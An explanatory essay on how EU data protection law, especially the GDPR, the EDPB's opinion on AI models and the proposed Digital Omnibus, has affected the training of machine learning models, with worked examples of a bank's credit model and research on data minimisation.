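# Did data protection law change how machine learning systems are built?

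## What data protection law asks at each stage of building a model

The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR) is Europe's main law on what organisations may do with information about people. The EU adopted it in April 2016, and it has applied since 25 May 2018, when it replaced a 1995 directive. The words "machine learning" do not appear in its articles, but much of the data that machine learning systems learn from concerns people, and before the law took effect many lawyers and lobbyists expected it to change how companies build these systems. Whether it did also matters for the safety laws that legislators are now writing for AI developers, because those laws use many of the same tools, such as risk assessments, published documents, regulators and fines.

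Most of the GDPR's duties fall on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. A processor, such as a cloud company that stores a bank's records, acts on the controller's instructions and has fewer duties. The law covers any controller with an establishment in the EU, wherever its computers are, and controllers elsewhere that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. It therefore covers a Californian company that offers a chatbot to users in France. It exempts private households, and the police when they pursue crimes. Each member state has a data protection authority, a regulator that investigates, orders changes and imposes fines. When a company operates across borders, the authority of the country where it has its main EU establishment handles the case as lead authority.

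Personal data means any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. *Algorithms that remember* (Veale, Binns and Edwards, 2018) gives dynamic IP addresses, browser fingerprints and smart meter readings as examples. Stricter rules apply to special categories of personal data, such as data on health, religion, political opinions and trade union membership. "Processing" includes collecting, storing, combining, consulting and erasing personal data, as well as training a model on it.

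A controller that breaks the basic principles, lacks a legal ground or violates people's rights can be fined up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum for failures in system design, record-keeping, security or impact assessments is €10 million or 2%, again whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximums are €2 billion and €1 billion.

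In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that would add provisions on AI training to the GDPR. The member states agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026) and kept the existing definition of personal data (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). The package is not yet law, and the European Parliament will probably not settle its own position before February 2027 (Cornelißen, *Daten-Omnibus*, 2026).

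### How a bank builds a credit model

Suppose a bank wants to predict which loan applicants will fail to repay. It first collects data, say the records of 100,000 past loans. Each row lists one borrower's income, existing debts, missed payments, years in the current job, and whether the borrower repaid. Staff then select how many years of records and which columns to use, and decide what to do about rows with gaps.

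Next comes training. The staff choose a type of model, and a common simple choice is logistic regression. It takes an applicant's details x₁ to xₙ and adds them up into a score,

z = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ,

which it converts into a probability of default, p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). The numbers w are the weights, and training means finding good values for them. A program goes through the old loans, compares the model's p with what happened (y = 1 for a default, y = 0 for a repaid loan) and computes an error for each, −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]. It then shifts the weights a little in the direction that lowers the average error, and repeats this until the error stops falling. If the weight on missed payments ends up at 0.7, each extra missed payment roughly doubles the odds of default, because e^0.7 is about 2.

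A neural network learns in much the same way but has far more weights, from thousands to many billions, arranged in layers. People can rarely tell what a single weight means. Language models go through the same stages, but they learn from text instead of loan records and predict the next piece of text instead of a default. Much of that text comes from the web and contains names, opinions and life stories that nobody wrote to train a model.

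After training, the bank can run a model of this kind with only the weights, without the old loan records. If it deletes one borrower's row the next day, the weights do not change.

In deployment, the bank enters a new applicant's details into the model and gets a probability, perhaps 0.12. A rule may automatically refuse everyone above 0.10, or a loan officer may use the number to decide. A language model produces text at this stage. Later, the bank will probably add the outcomes of its new loans to the data and train the model again.

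### Which duty applies when

The five duties that matter most for a model reach the bank at different points.

| Duty | Stage | What the bank must do | Highest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment (Article 35) | Before processing starts | Write down the risks to borrowers and the safeguards | €10m or 2% |
| Legal ground (Article 6) | Collection and training | Have consent, a contract, a legitimate interest or another ground on the law's list | €20m or 4% |
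| Data minimisation (Article 5) | Selection of data | Keep to the data that the purpose needs | €20m or 4% |
| Erasure (Article 17) | Any time after collection | Delete a person's data on a valid request | €20m or 4% |
| Explanation (Articles 13 to 15 and 22) | Mainly deployment | Give meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions, and let people contest them | €20m or 4% |

The table is simplified. The bank must give customers notice about automated decisions when it collects their data, well before it uses any model to refuse them a loan. The right to erasure has exceptions, such as when another law requires the bank to keep its records. The rules on automated decisions apply in full only when a decision has legal or similarly serious effects and no human has a real part in it, so they do not apply in full if a loan officer actually weighs the score.

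Article 25 of the GDPR, on data protection by design, applies at every stage. It obliges controllers to build principles such as minimisation into their systems, both when they plan the processing and while they carry it out. This is the closest the GDPR comes to instructing engineers, but the instruction is soft because controllers may take cost and the state of the art into account.

Data protection law applies least to the finished model. Veale, Binns and Edwards observe that the GDPR touches machine learning "largely indirectly", through the personal data used to train a model and the personal data to which it is later applied. A model that a company has built but not yet decided to use is usually thought to carry no data protection rights or duties. If the bank sells its credit model to another lender but keeps the loan records, the GDPR barely applies to the sale, as long as the model's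 weights do not themselves count as personal data. Veale and colleagues noted that companies were already moving from trading data to trading or renting out models, partly for this reason. They also found few solid protections against models that only advise a human decision-maker or that mostly affect groups.

Other models fall outside the GDPR entirely, so the law could only have changed part of machine learning. A system that forecasts the weather from satellite readings or finds cracks in turbine blades may never use personal data, in which case its developer has no obligations under the GDPR. The same is true of a model trained on properly anonymous records, though how often records are properly anonymous is disputed.

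### What people expected between 2016 and 2018

On the day the GDPR began to apply, Lilian Edwards, then a law professor at the University of Strathclyde, said that "big data is completely opposed to the basis of data protection" (Meyer 2018, *AI Has a Big Privacy Problem*). She thought people who spoke of reconciling the two had been glib.

She argued that big data and machine learning fit poorly with several legal duties. Companies must name a purpose, collect only the data they need for it and delete the data afterwards, but big data projects collect a great deal, find uses for it later and rarely delete any. Consent is valid only if people know what they are consenting to, which is difficult when the company itself does not yet know. Companies must also explain the logic of automated decisions, but machine learning systems do not follow written rules that a company could cite. She was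 equally doubtful about the usual ways around these problems. Sensitive data generally require explicit consent, and anonymising a dataset often fails because people can be identified again when enough of it is combined with other data. She said that work on explainable systems existed but was still very academic.

Industry-minded critics saw the same conflict but drew the opposite conclusion. *The Impact of the EU's New Data Protection Regulation on AI* (Wallace and Castro, 2018), written for the think tank Center for Data Innovation, predicted that the law would hold back AI in Europe and put EU firms at a disadvantage against competitors in North America and Asia. In the press release from ITIF (2018), Wallace warned that Europe would end up with "second-tier status" in the algorithmic economy unless the EU amended the law. The release conceded that many uses of AI involve no personal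 data.

A third group, made up of scholars and activists, hoped for what Wallace and Castro feared. *Some HCI Priorities for GDPR-Compliant Machine Learning* (Veale, Binns and Van Kleek, 2018) describes how they had turned to the GDPR as a tool for "algorithmic accountability", which means making the people behind automated systems answer for them. Veale, Binns and Van Kleek point out that the law covers personal data, and that its makers did not mean it to govern decision-making to any great extent. By then, a short workshop paper on a "right to an explanation" had become famous, and lawyers had replied that whether such a right existed was far from simple.

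These forecasts do little to settle what developers would do. Even if Edwards was right that the practice and the law were incompatible, the practice might not have changed. Regulators could read the law generously, or companies could carry on and take the risk. Her paper with Veale and Binns, published later in 2018, is consistent with her remark to the press, because the conflict she described is about data, and the law can be very strict about data while barely touching the model.

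### Four levels of change

"Changed how systems are built" can mean anything from adding a paragraph to a website to using a different algorithm. The scale below shows this range for the bank.

1. Documents. The bank rewrites its privacy notice and files an impact assessment, and the credit model runs as before.
2. Data handling and product features. It deletes old applications after a set period, adds a form for objections, or puts a button on the refusal letter that sends the case to a human.
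3. Training data and training method. It drops the postcode column from the training set, or trains with added random noise so that no single borrower leaves much of a trace.
4. The model's type, objective or weights. It gives up a neural network for a logistic regression that its staff can explain, or deletes a model that it trained unlawfully.

Levels 3 and 4 are changes to model internals, and Edwards's forecast implied that companies would make them if they obeyed the law as she read it. Some cases are borderline. A tool that explains each refusal without changing the underlying model belongs to level 2, as does a filter that stops a chatbot from printing somebody's address. Changing the training data also shifts the weights somewhat, but it counts as level 3 unless the developer set out to alter or discard the weights themselves. The scale measures how deep into the system a change goes,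 not how much good it does. An applicant wrongly refused by a computer may gain more from the button than from the bank's choice of algorithm.

Level 1 is the easiest to document. *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR's (In-)Effectiveness* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a study that ran a data-mining tool over hundreds of privacy policies from before and after the GDPR. The policies had clearly improved, but the passages on people's rights and on sharing data with law enforcement were often still terse or vague. Another study in the review found that all 13 cloud providers it examined had updated their data processing agreements.

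### Telling the law's effect from everything else

Suppose the bank did replace its neural network with a logistic regression in 2019. It might have done so because of the GDPR, or because the simpler model was cheaper to maintain, the security team wanted to keep fewer sensitive records for it, explainable AI was in fashion, or banking supervisors and consumer credit law were already pressing the bank to explain its decisions. The effect of the GDPR is the difference between what the bank did and what it would have done without the law. Researchers have to estimate the latter, called the counterfactual, because nobody can observe it.

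Researchers usually estimate the law's effect by using a comparison group. Suppose the share of European lenders with simple models rose from 50% to 60% after 2018, while the share of American lenders rose from 50% to 57%. A before-and-after comparison would attribute ten percentage points to the GDPR, but subtracting the American trend would leave three. That estimate is right only if the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount and the law didn't affect the American lenders. The second condition may not hold, because the GDPR also binds foreign companies that serve people in Europe. If those companies change their systems worldwide, the comparison misses part of the effect.

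The timing also makes the GDPR's effect hard to isolate. Companies had two years' notice, so some of the response will have come before May 2018, and a study that treats 2017 as the world without the GDPR will miss it. Many of the duties, as Veale and colleagues note, were strengthened versions of ones in the 1995 directive, and the GDPR mainly added a general duty to demonstrate compliance and much larger fines. In early 2018, the scandal over Facebook and Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users, also made headlines around the world. A company that tightened its data handling that spring may have been reacting more to the scandal than to the regulation.

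Randomised experiments avoid these problems, but they suit small questions, because a company can vary a consent request between households but no one can vary a regulation that way. Li and colleagues report an experiment with 33,629 client households of a telecoms company, in which consent to profiling unexpectedly went up, to 64% compared with 53%. This result is also about consent, which is an input to a model, and not about the model itself.

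The most convincing evidence that the law changed model internals would be a regulator's order that names a change, followed by the change, or a developer's own records of why it chose one design over another. Such evidence is scarce. Li and colleagues reviewed 125 empirical studies published between 1995 and March 2022, and most of the evidence in them was either self-reported or publicly available data. They warn against calling the law simply a success or a failure, and against applying a finding about one part of it, such as consent, to the whole. Companies publish their privacy notices but mostly not their training code, so researchers will find a change at level 1 much more readily than one at level 3 or 4. The absence of published cases is therefore only weak evidence that developers did not change their models.

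## The legal ground for training on personal data

A developer needs a legal ground before it collects any personal data. Article 6 of the GDPR lists six grounds, and three of them matter to companies that train models: consent, contract and legitimate interest. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, gave its main guidance on the choice in December 2024. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) ranks no ground above another and leaves the controller to pick the right one. The choice matters a great deal in practice because only consent requires a developer to ask people first.

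### Consent, contract and legitimate interest

Consent means that a person freely agrees to a specific use of their data, knowing what the use is, and can withdraw that agreement at any time. The contract ground covers only what a company must do with a person's data to fulfill an agreement with them. Under legitimate interest, a company can use data without people's agreement if it weighs its own interest against their rights and those rights do not outweigh it, but people can object.

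When a customer applies for a loan, the contract ground covers the bank's use of her income figures, because the bank needs them to decide. It does not cover training next year's credit model on 100,000 old loans, since the bank could honour those loans without doing so. For that, the bank would have to ask the borrowers for consent or rely on legitimate interest. If it asks and 60,000 agree, the bank can train the model only on their loans. If borrowers who defaulted are less willing to agree, the model will underestimate how often people default.

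Finding a legal ground is even harder for web text. A developer that copies millions of pages has no contract with the people who wrote them or the people they wrote about, and usually cannot reach either group to ask for consent. The remaining ground is legitimate interest. Cornelißen notes that developers already rely on it often, although lawyers have disputed whether they may.

To train on special categories of data, such as health or religion, a developer needs both a legal ground under Article 6 and one of the exceptions in Article 9, which do not include legitimate interest. The exceptions that come closest to fitting web text are explicit consent and the one for information that the person has "manifestly made public" herself. A blogger who writes about her own diabetes may meet the second exception, but it does not cover her mention of her brother's depression in the same post, because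 he did not make that information public himself.

### The three-step test on scraped text

Ireland's Data Protection Commission, the lead authority for many of the largest technology companies, asked the EDPB for its opinion because the national authorities had no common position on AI models. The opinion is addressed to those authorities, and courts can interpret the law differently. The opinion builds on a test that every controller must pass before relying on legitimate interest.

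Suppose a company copies ten million forum pages to train a chatbot. On one of them, a woman posting under her own name describes the debts her divorce left her with.

The company first states its interest, which must be lawful, precisely worded and real at the time. Most serious developers will meet this requirement. The EDPB lists developing a conversational agent to assist users as an example of an interest that can qualify. A plan to collect text now and find a use for it later would fail, because the interest would be speculative.

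Next, the company has to show that it needs the personal data. The EDPB wants authorities to ask whether the processing will serve the purpose and whether a less intrusive method would work just as well. If the company could reach its goal with a model that involves no personal data, the processing is unnecessary and the company cannot rely on this ground. Authorities should also check whether the amount of personal data is proportionate. A developer will argue that language models need enormous amounts of text and that most text mentions people, which explains why it wants the forum page but not why it needs the woman's name. The EDPB suggests replacing real names and email addresses in training data with invented ones, which it thinks is particularly suitable for language models.

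The last step weighs the company's interest against hers. Her post contains financial details, which the EDPB treats as highly private even though they are not a special category. Scraping also counts against the company because it collects large amounts of data about many people indiscriminately. Much also depends on whether she could reasonably expect her post to be used this way. Authorities should consider whether the post was public, what privacy settings the forum offered, whether she has any relationship with the developer and whether she knows that the post is still online. A sentence about AI training in the developer's privacy policy is not enough to show that she could expect this use, and in this example she has never heard of the developer.

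If the balance goes against the company, it can add safeguards and weigh again. Only measures beyond what the GDPR already demands count as extra. For scraping, the EDPB's examples include:

- leaving out sites whose subject matter is especially sensitive, and sites that signal through a robots.txt file that they do not want scraping
- setting limits on collection, for example by date
- keeping an opt-out list that people can join before collection starts
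- waiting for some time between collecting the data and training on it, so that people can use their rights

An unconditional opt-out also goes further than the law requires. Under Article 21, a person who objects must give reasons that relate to her own situation, and the company may refuse if it can show compelling grounds that override hers.

On the four-level scale, masking names and excluding sites would be level 3, changes to training data. So would differential privacy (training with added random noise), which the EDPB also mentions. But the EDPB calls its list non-exhaustive and non-prescriptive, so no developer has to adopt any particular item, and authorities judge each case. Every developer must produce a written assessment of the three steps, which is a level 1 document. How far a developer goes beyond that depends on how strictly its authority applies the balancing test.

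### If the training was unlawful

If a developer fails the test and trains anyway, the EDPB says an authority can impose a fine, temporarily restrict the processing, or order the developer to erase the unlawful part of the dataset. If partial erasure is impossible, the authority can order the developer to erase the whole dataset, the model, or both. This last power reaches level 4 directly. Authorities must use it proportionately, however, and may consider technical and financial feasibility and whether retraining would fix the problem. Deletion orders are therefore least likely for the largest and most expensive models.

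Whether anyone may keep using an unlawfully trained model depends first on whether it still contains personal data, which is disputed. If it does, and the company that trained it also runs a chatbot on it, the EDPB neither automatically permits nor forbids the chatbot. But if the company relies on legitimate interest for the chatbot too, the unlawful training counts against it when it again weighs its interests against those of the people whose data it uses.

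If another company buys or licenses the model, authorities should check whether it looked into the model's origins, for example by asking where the data came from and whether an authority or court had found an infringement. A buyer that knew of such a finding cannot claim ignorance. The AI Act, the EU's separate law on AI systems, requires providers of high-risk systems to declare that they comply with data protection law. The EDPB says that authorities may take this declaration into account, but that it is not conclusive proof of compliance.

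The outcome is different if the developer makes the model anonymous, so that the chance of anyone getting personal data out of it is insignificant. The GDPR then does not apply to running the model, and the unlawful training does not make its later use unlawful. The authority can still punish the training itself, and the developer must do more than assert that the model is anonymous. This changes training by giving developers a reason to stop their models from memorising people's details, but it also lets a company take data without a legal ground, anonymise the model and keep it.

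### Meta and the posts of its European users

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, told its European users in spring 2024 that it would start training its AI models on their public posts in late June, with legitimate interest as its legal ground. The privacy organisation noyb, founded by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, filed complaints in eleven countries, and the Irish regulator asked Meta to wait. Meta paused the plan in mid-June.

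During the pause, Meta talked to the Irish regulator and other authorities. The law firm Freshfields (2025) reports that Meta further developed its safeguards, including a right to object, and introduced technical measures to de-identify the data. Freshfields' account is sympathetic to Meta, whose later court victory it calls convincing, and it doesn't detail what the de-identification removes. In April 2025 Meta announced that training would begin on 27 May, about a year later than planned. It would use public posts by adults and notified users in the app or by email, according to Mondaq. Users had until 26 May to object, according to the law firm Loschelder's *Darf Meta personenbezogene Daten für ihr KI-Training verwenden?* (2025).

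A German consumer association, the Verbraucherzentrale NRW, sent Meta a warning letter on 30 April and on 12 May asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne for an injunction. The Hamburg data protection authority meanwhile opened urgent proceedings. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), the authority wanted to keep German users' data out of the training for at least three more months.

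The Cologne court refused the injunction on 23 May. It applied the three steps much as the EDPB had set out. According to Digital Policy Alert's summary of the judgment, the court found that Meta had a legitimate purpose and needed large volumes of data, and that its interests prevailed given the safeguards. The association had also argued that Meta breached the Digital Markets Act, an EU law on the largest platforms, by merging data from different services. The court disagreed because Meta does not combine one user's data across services.

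The court's reasoning is weakest on sensitive information. The judges held that someone who reveals her illness in a public post has made it public herself, since an average user must know that anyone can read it. That does not cover other people she mentions. According to heise online's *Cologne ruling*, the court assumed that the ban on processing sensitive data applies to their data only once they ask for removal from the post or the training set, though the judges were not entirely sure of this. If a man has no Facebook account and his sister writes about his illness there, he receives no notice and would have to ask for the removal of a post he does not know about. The judgment was also issued in urgent proceedings and is final only for those.

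Meta started training on 27 May as announced. The notices are a level 1 change, and the objection form is a level 2 change. Leaving out the posts of people who objected changes the training data, which is level 3, and so does the de-identification if it works as described. The pause had a larger effect on the training data while it lasted, because it prevented a year's worth of planned training on European posts. No authority or court made Meta alter or withdraw a trained model.

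### X, Grok and the Irish High Court

X, formerly Twitter, did not announce its plan in advance. In July 2024, users in the EU found a new setting that let xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, train its Grok model on their public posts unless they switched it off (Euronews, 2024). The data went back to 7 May, so X appears to have been using posts for about two months before users could refuse.

The Irish regulator applied urgently to the High Court in Dublin on 8 August, and X agreed the same day to suspend its use of European users' posts it had processed between 7 May and 1 August. On 4 September, according to the Data Protection Commission (2024), the court struck out the case after X promised to keep to those terms permanently. The same day, the regulator sent the EDPB the questions that led to Opinion 28/2024, including what should happen to a model built on unlawful data.

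The Journal reported from the hearing that X agreed to delete the posts it had gathered for Grok between 7 May and 1 August and not process them again. This did not rule out training on later posts, although Euronews wrote that X had agreed to stop collecting EU users' data for AI training permanently.

Deleting the posts is a change in data handling (level 2), and keeping them out of future training sets is a level 3 change. As reported, the undertaking did not cover any version of Grok already trained on the posts. Since the case ended without a judgment, nobody established publicly whether such a version existed, and X did not have to retrain or withdraw a model. As with the bank's credit model, deleting the data after training would not change the weights.

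The two cases suggest that timing matters more than the legal argument. Meta's regulator stepped in before training, and European posts stayed out of its models for a year. X's regulator stepped in after the company had used the data for months, and recovered only the data.

### Launches that came late

The simplest way for a developer to deal with a legal risk in Europe is to launch elsewhere first. Google did this with Bard, the chatbot it later renamed Gemini. In June 2023 the Irish regulator said it had not received enough information about Bard's effects on privacy, including an impact assessment, and Google put off the EU launch. It launched there in July with clearer information and more controls for users, which are changes at levels 1 and 2. The delay lasted weeks, and its cause is well established because the regulator itself gave the reason. That spring, OpenAI had withdrawn ChatGPT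 from Italy for about a month after an order from the Italian authority.

Meta's reasons are less convincing. When it paused its training plan in June 2024, it said it could not launch its assistant, Meta AI, in Europe for the time being, because without local data the product would be second-rate. But it launched Meta AI there in March 2025, two months before it began training on European posts, so the assistant evidently did not need them. In July 2024 Meta also said it would withhold its coming multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text, from the EU, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment. It still planned to release them in the United Kingdom, whose data protection law is almost the same as the GDPR. Doubt about how European regulators would apply the rules therefore explains the decision better than the wording of the rules does.

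Some late launches in Europe have nothing to do with data protection. Apple held its Apple Intelligence features back from iPhones in the EU in 2024, citing the Digital Markets Act, and released them there in April 2025. Counting every late European launch as an effect of the GDPR would therefore overstate the law's influence. A late launch also usually changes only who may use a model and when, not how it is built.

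### The Digital Omnibus and its article on AI training

The European Commission wants to settle the argument over legitimate interest by amending the GDPR. Its Digital Omnibus package of November 2025 contains amendments to the GDPR, the cookie rules, the Data Act and the AI Act, with a promised saving of €5 billion by 2029, according to *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026). The part on the AI Act, which postpones some of the Act's deadlines, has been in force since July 2026. The part on data, which also covers cookie banners, automated decisions and data breach reporting, is still being negotiated.

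The Commission proposed a new Article 88c, under which developing and operating an AI system could count as a legitimate interest. Developers would still have to show that the processing is necessary and pass the balancing test. They would also have to minimise data, be transparent and give people an unconditional right to object, according to Digital Watch's *Proposed GDPR changes target AI development*.

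The member states, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, changed their minds about this more than once. A compromise draft of 15 April 2026 deleted the article, and Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* treated the matter as settled. Five weeks later a new draft restored it, as Tar and Newman (2026) reported in *AI systems may rely on ‘legitimate interest,’ EU simplification package draft says*. The Council's final position of 21 October keeps it as Article 88 bis.

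Cornelißen gives the fullest account of that position. Under it, companies could process personal data for AI on the basis of legitimate interest, without consent. The balancing test would remain, because it is part of that ground. Safeguards and the Article 21 right to object would apply to AI processing on any legal ground, so people could object where they previously could not, for instance when a company processes their data under a contract. Companies could still refuse an objection on compelling grounds, so the right would be weaker than the unconditional one the Commission had offered.

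A new exception would allow sensitive data to be in the training data incidentally, as long as the developer did not collect them on purpose. A developer that found such data would have to delete them or, if that was technically impossible, keep them out of the model's outputs and away from third parties. According to Agence Europe, an earlier draft from May gave re-engineering the model as an example of the disproportionate effort that would excuse a developer from erasing the data. The law would then require a change to the dataset where that is easy and an output filter where it is not, and would explicitly spare the developer a change at level 4.

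Another provision covers pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names and someone else holds the key. Under the provision, a company that could not identify the people behind the codes would not be handling personal data. This may matter more than the article on AI to developers that buy training data, since it could take their purchases outside the GDPR.

### The case for the change and the case against

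Supporters say the new article provides legal certainty. Regulators already accept that AI development can be a legitimate interest, but the law firm Osborne Clarke says that relying on this ground is often difficult in practice. *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026), by the Brussels think tank CERRE, counts the article among the package's real gains because it removes an uncertainty that has held back European AI development. CERRE also warns that other parts of the package could bring back fragmentation and uncertainty. Irish ministers, who led the Council's final talks, promised lower compliance costs and more innovation without lowering data protection standards.

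Schrems calls the result a "digital expropriation". *AI* (2026), which noyb published two days after the vote, argues that AI companies' interests would now generally override people's rights, even those of people who have never been their customers and whose data are decades old. The organisation dismisses the safeguards, arguing that the duties they refer to would apply anyway. It expects the largest American companies to gain most, because they already have the data and capital, which most European firms lack on that scale.

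The two sides disagree mainly about whether the balancing test would still matter. noyb reads the article as making AI processing lawful automatically. Cornelißen thinks a company would still have to weigh interests in each case, and for the same reason beck-live's *Digital Omnibus*, a commentary on the Commission's version, concludes that companies would gain little. If the test survives, the article settles only that AI development can be a legitimate interest, which the EDPB had already accepted for chatbots. The Cologne judgment also suggests that the article would change little, since Meta won under the existing law. noyb's worry is more plausible in practice than on paper, because an authority that wants to find against a developer would have to argue against a legal ground that lawmakers had written for AI.

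The exception for sensitive data is the bigger legal change, because Article 9 has nothing like it today. Developers that scrape the web can hardly avoid processing such data now, and the exception would make this lawful, adapting the law to the way companies build models.

Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, but noyb says that Germany supported it. Both may be partly right. The German objections that Rudl reports concern cookies and the lack of a prior impact study, so the government could have opposed the package while accepting its article on AI.

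The European Parliament has yet to take a position. Its civil liberties and industry committees are preparing a joint report, and members tabled amendments over the summer, according to *Ανοιχτές άδειες και αποκλειστικές συμφωνίες* (2026). For its *Ranking* (2026), noyb reviewed more than 1,000 amendments on the GDPR and the cookie rules alone. Negotiations between Parliament, Council and Commission can start only after the Parliament has voted. Until those negotiations finish, developers in Europe train on personal data under the existing Article 6 and the EDPB's three steps.

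## Data minimisation and purpose limitation

A developer that has a legal ground for training still has to limit what it trains on. Two of the basic principles in Article 5 of the GDPR set such limits. Purpose limitation means that a controller must collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and may not later process them in ways incompatible with those purposes. Data minimisation means that the data must be "adequate" and "relevant" to those purposes, and that the controller may not process more than is "necessary" for them.

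The limits are easy to apply to many services. The European Commission gives the example of a car-sharing company, which may need customers' names, addresses and credit card numbers, and perhaps information about a disability, but not their racial origin. The limits are harder to apply to training a model, because developers often don't know what they will use the model for and more data usually makes it better.

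The bank, for instance, collected its repayment records to administer loans, so training a credit model on them is a new purpose. It may do this if the new purpose is compatible with the original one. *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems* (Biega and Finck, 2021) lists what regulators consider: how closely the purposes are related, what customers would reasonably expect, how sensitive the data are, how the new use affects people, and what safeguards the controller adds. Using the records to predict defaults on the bank's own loans would probably be compatible, but passing them to a car insurer to set premiums probably would not.

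The GDPR treats further processing for research or statistics as compatible with the purpose the data was collected for, and Biega and Finck suggest that training a model on many people's data might count as statistics. Using the model on one person would not, because the GDPR's recitals exclude results that support decisions about individuals. The exception therefore suits a credit model poorly, since the bank trains it to make such decisions.

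*The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025) observes that the purpose of machine learning is to find patterns people did not anticipate. For reasons like this, some lawyers argued before 2018 that purpose limitation was outdated and should be dropped, but EU lawmakers kept it. They also tightened the minimisation rule, which in the 1995 directive had only ruled out "excessive" data.

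### Half a point for 30,000 people

Suppose the bank's model misjudges a share of new applicants equal to

error = 0.10 + 1/√n,

where n is the number of past loans it learned from. No amount of data removes the 0.10, because some borrowers lose their jobs after the bank has lent to them. With 10,000 records the error is 0.10 + 1/100 = 0.11, and with 40,000 it is 0.10 + 1/200 = 0.105. Going from 11% to 10.5% therefore takes the records of 30,000 more people, and getting down to 10.25% would take 160,000 records in all.

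Whether the bank may use the extra 30,000 records depends on how it has described its purpose. If it wants a model that is wrong about no more than 11% of applicants, 10,000 records are enough. If it wants the most accurate model it can build, 10,000 records serve that purpose less well, so the bank can argue that it needs all 40,000. According to the EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), minimisation does not prohibit training on large volumes of data, only on personal data that the purpose does not require.

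Half a point also means 500 fewer mistakes for every 100,000 applicants, some of which would have been undeserved refusals. The gain may be larger for some groups than for others. If the first 10,000 records included only 200 self-employed borrowers, the extra records could improve predictions for them by much more than half a point. Biega and Finck point out that the requirement that data be "adequate" can then oblige a controller to process more data.

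The bank would therefore probably be allowed the extra records if it had measured the gain and could show why it mattered. Its argument would be much weaker at a million records, where a second million would lower the error only from 10.1% to about 10.07%. The GDPR does not specify a threshold between these two cases.

### Making "necessary" computable

Computer scientists have tried to draw that line with mathematics. Biega, Potash and colleagues (2020), in *Operationalizing the Legal Principle of Data Minimization for Personalization*, tied the purpose to a measure of performance. On their reading, the necessary data are the least a system needs to perform about as well as it would with everything. If k is the number of items the system keeps per user and λ is the loss of quality that its designer will tolerate, the definition can take two forms:

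- Global minimisation: find the smallest k for which average quality across all users falls by no more than λ.
- Per-user minimisation: find the smallest k for which no single user's quality falls by more than λ.

The researchers tested the idea on film recommendations, using about 170,000 ratings by 2,500 users of the MovieLens website, and checked the results on Google ratings of places. They gave two recommenders the full histories of 70% of the users. For each of the other users, they supplied only 1, 3, 7, 15 or 100 ratings, chosen at random or by rules such as "most recent", and the recommenders predicted ratings that had been held back. One recommender used nearest neighbours, predicting a rating from those of people with similar taste. The other used matrix factorisation, describing each user and film with 30 learned numbers.

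With full histories, the matrix method had a typical error of 0.818 on a scale from half a star to five stars. The error was 0.828 with 15 random ratings per user and 0.876 with one. The nearest-neighbour method got worse by more, from 0.915 with full histories to 0.963 with 15 ratings and 1.062 with one. Keeping 15 ratings meant withholding 79% of these users' data, so a system could meet the global definition with far less data. But some individuals got much worse recommendations, so a company bound by the per-user definition could discard much less.

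The small average loss makes minimisation look somewhat better than it is. Three neighbouring values (3, 3.5 and 4 stars) made up 61% of the ratings, so even a crude guess is seldom far off. The system had also already learned from the complete histories of most users, so the experiment shows that an established service can collect little data from new users, but not that the service could have been built with so little data from everyone.

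Shanmugam, Shabanian and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Limit Data Collection via Scaling Laws*, proposed a method called FIDO for deciding when a company should stop collecting data. FIDO gathers a batch of data, trains the model on subsets of different sizes and fits a curve of error against the amount of data. It repeats this until the slope of the curve drops below a chosen threshold. The curve has three joined pieces: an early stage with too little data, a middle stage in which error falls steadily, and a late stage in which it hardly falls.

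On a set of Google business ratings from 1,500 users, collected in batches of 2%, FIDO stopped after 41% of the available data. In hindsight, the ideal stopping point was 42%. The usual method, which fits a single curve to the whole process, stopped at 62%. A company that relied on it in good faith would have collected almost 50% more data than it needed.

The bank could use the same rule. The slope of its error curve is −1/(2n^1.5), so at 10,000 records each further record lowers the error by 0.0000005. With that threshold the bank would stop at 10,000 records, with 0.0000002 at about 18,400, and with 0.00000005 at about 46,400. FIDO finds the stopping point accurately once somebody has chosen the threshold, but Shanmugam and colleagues leave that choice to the company. They suggest asking users what they prefer, or choosing a threshold so small that users would not notice the difference.

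They also found a fairness problem. Some methods save data by asking only for the most informative ratings, and these took a large share of their data from a few users.

Ganesh, Shokri and colleagues (2024), in *The Data Minimization Principle in Machine Learning*, treated minimisation as an optimisation problem. For each cell of a data table, such as one customer's age, the controller either keeps the value or hides it. The task is to

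minimise the number of cells kept, subject to J(kept) − J(all) ≤ α.

J(all) is the error of a model trained on the whole table, and J(kept) is the error of one trained only on the kept cells. Both errors are measured on the full data. The controller will accept an increase in error of at most α. The problem has two levels because testing any choice of cells means training a model on it. Exact solutions are infeasible, so the researchers compared approximate ones.

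One of the study's datasets covered 11,162 customers from a bank's telemarketing campaign. An evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varies its best solutions, cut the data to 18.75% of their original size with a 2% drop in accuracy, and to 6.25% with a 5% drop. The researchers then ran it five times with different random settings, discarding three quarters of the data each time, and the data kept by any two runs overlapped by no more than about a quarter. Many different subsets are therefore sufficient, and a regulator could rarely identify a particular value as unnecessary.

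Removing data also did not protect people in proportion to the amount removed. On images of handwritten digits, an attacker who had the original records could still match nearly all of them to the minimised ones when only about a fifth of the data remained. Removing whole columns protected people poorly, because the remaining columns could single them out. Making the algorithm prefer to hide distinctive values cut the risk by more than half on the digits, with the same loss of accuracy.

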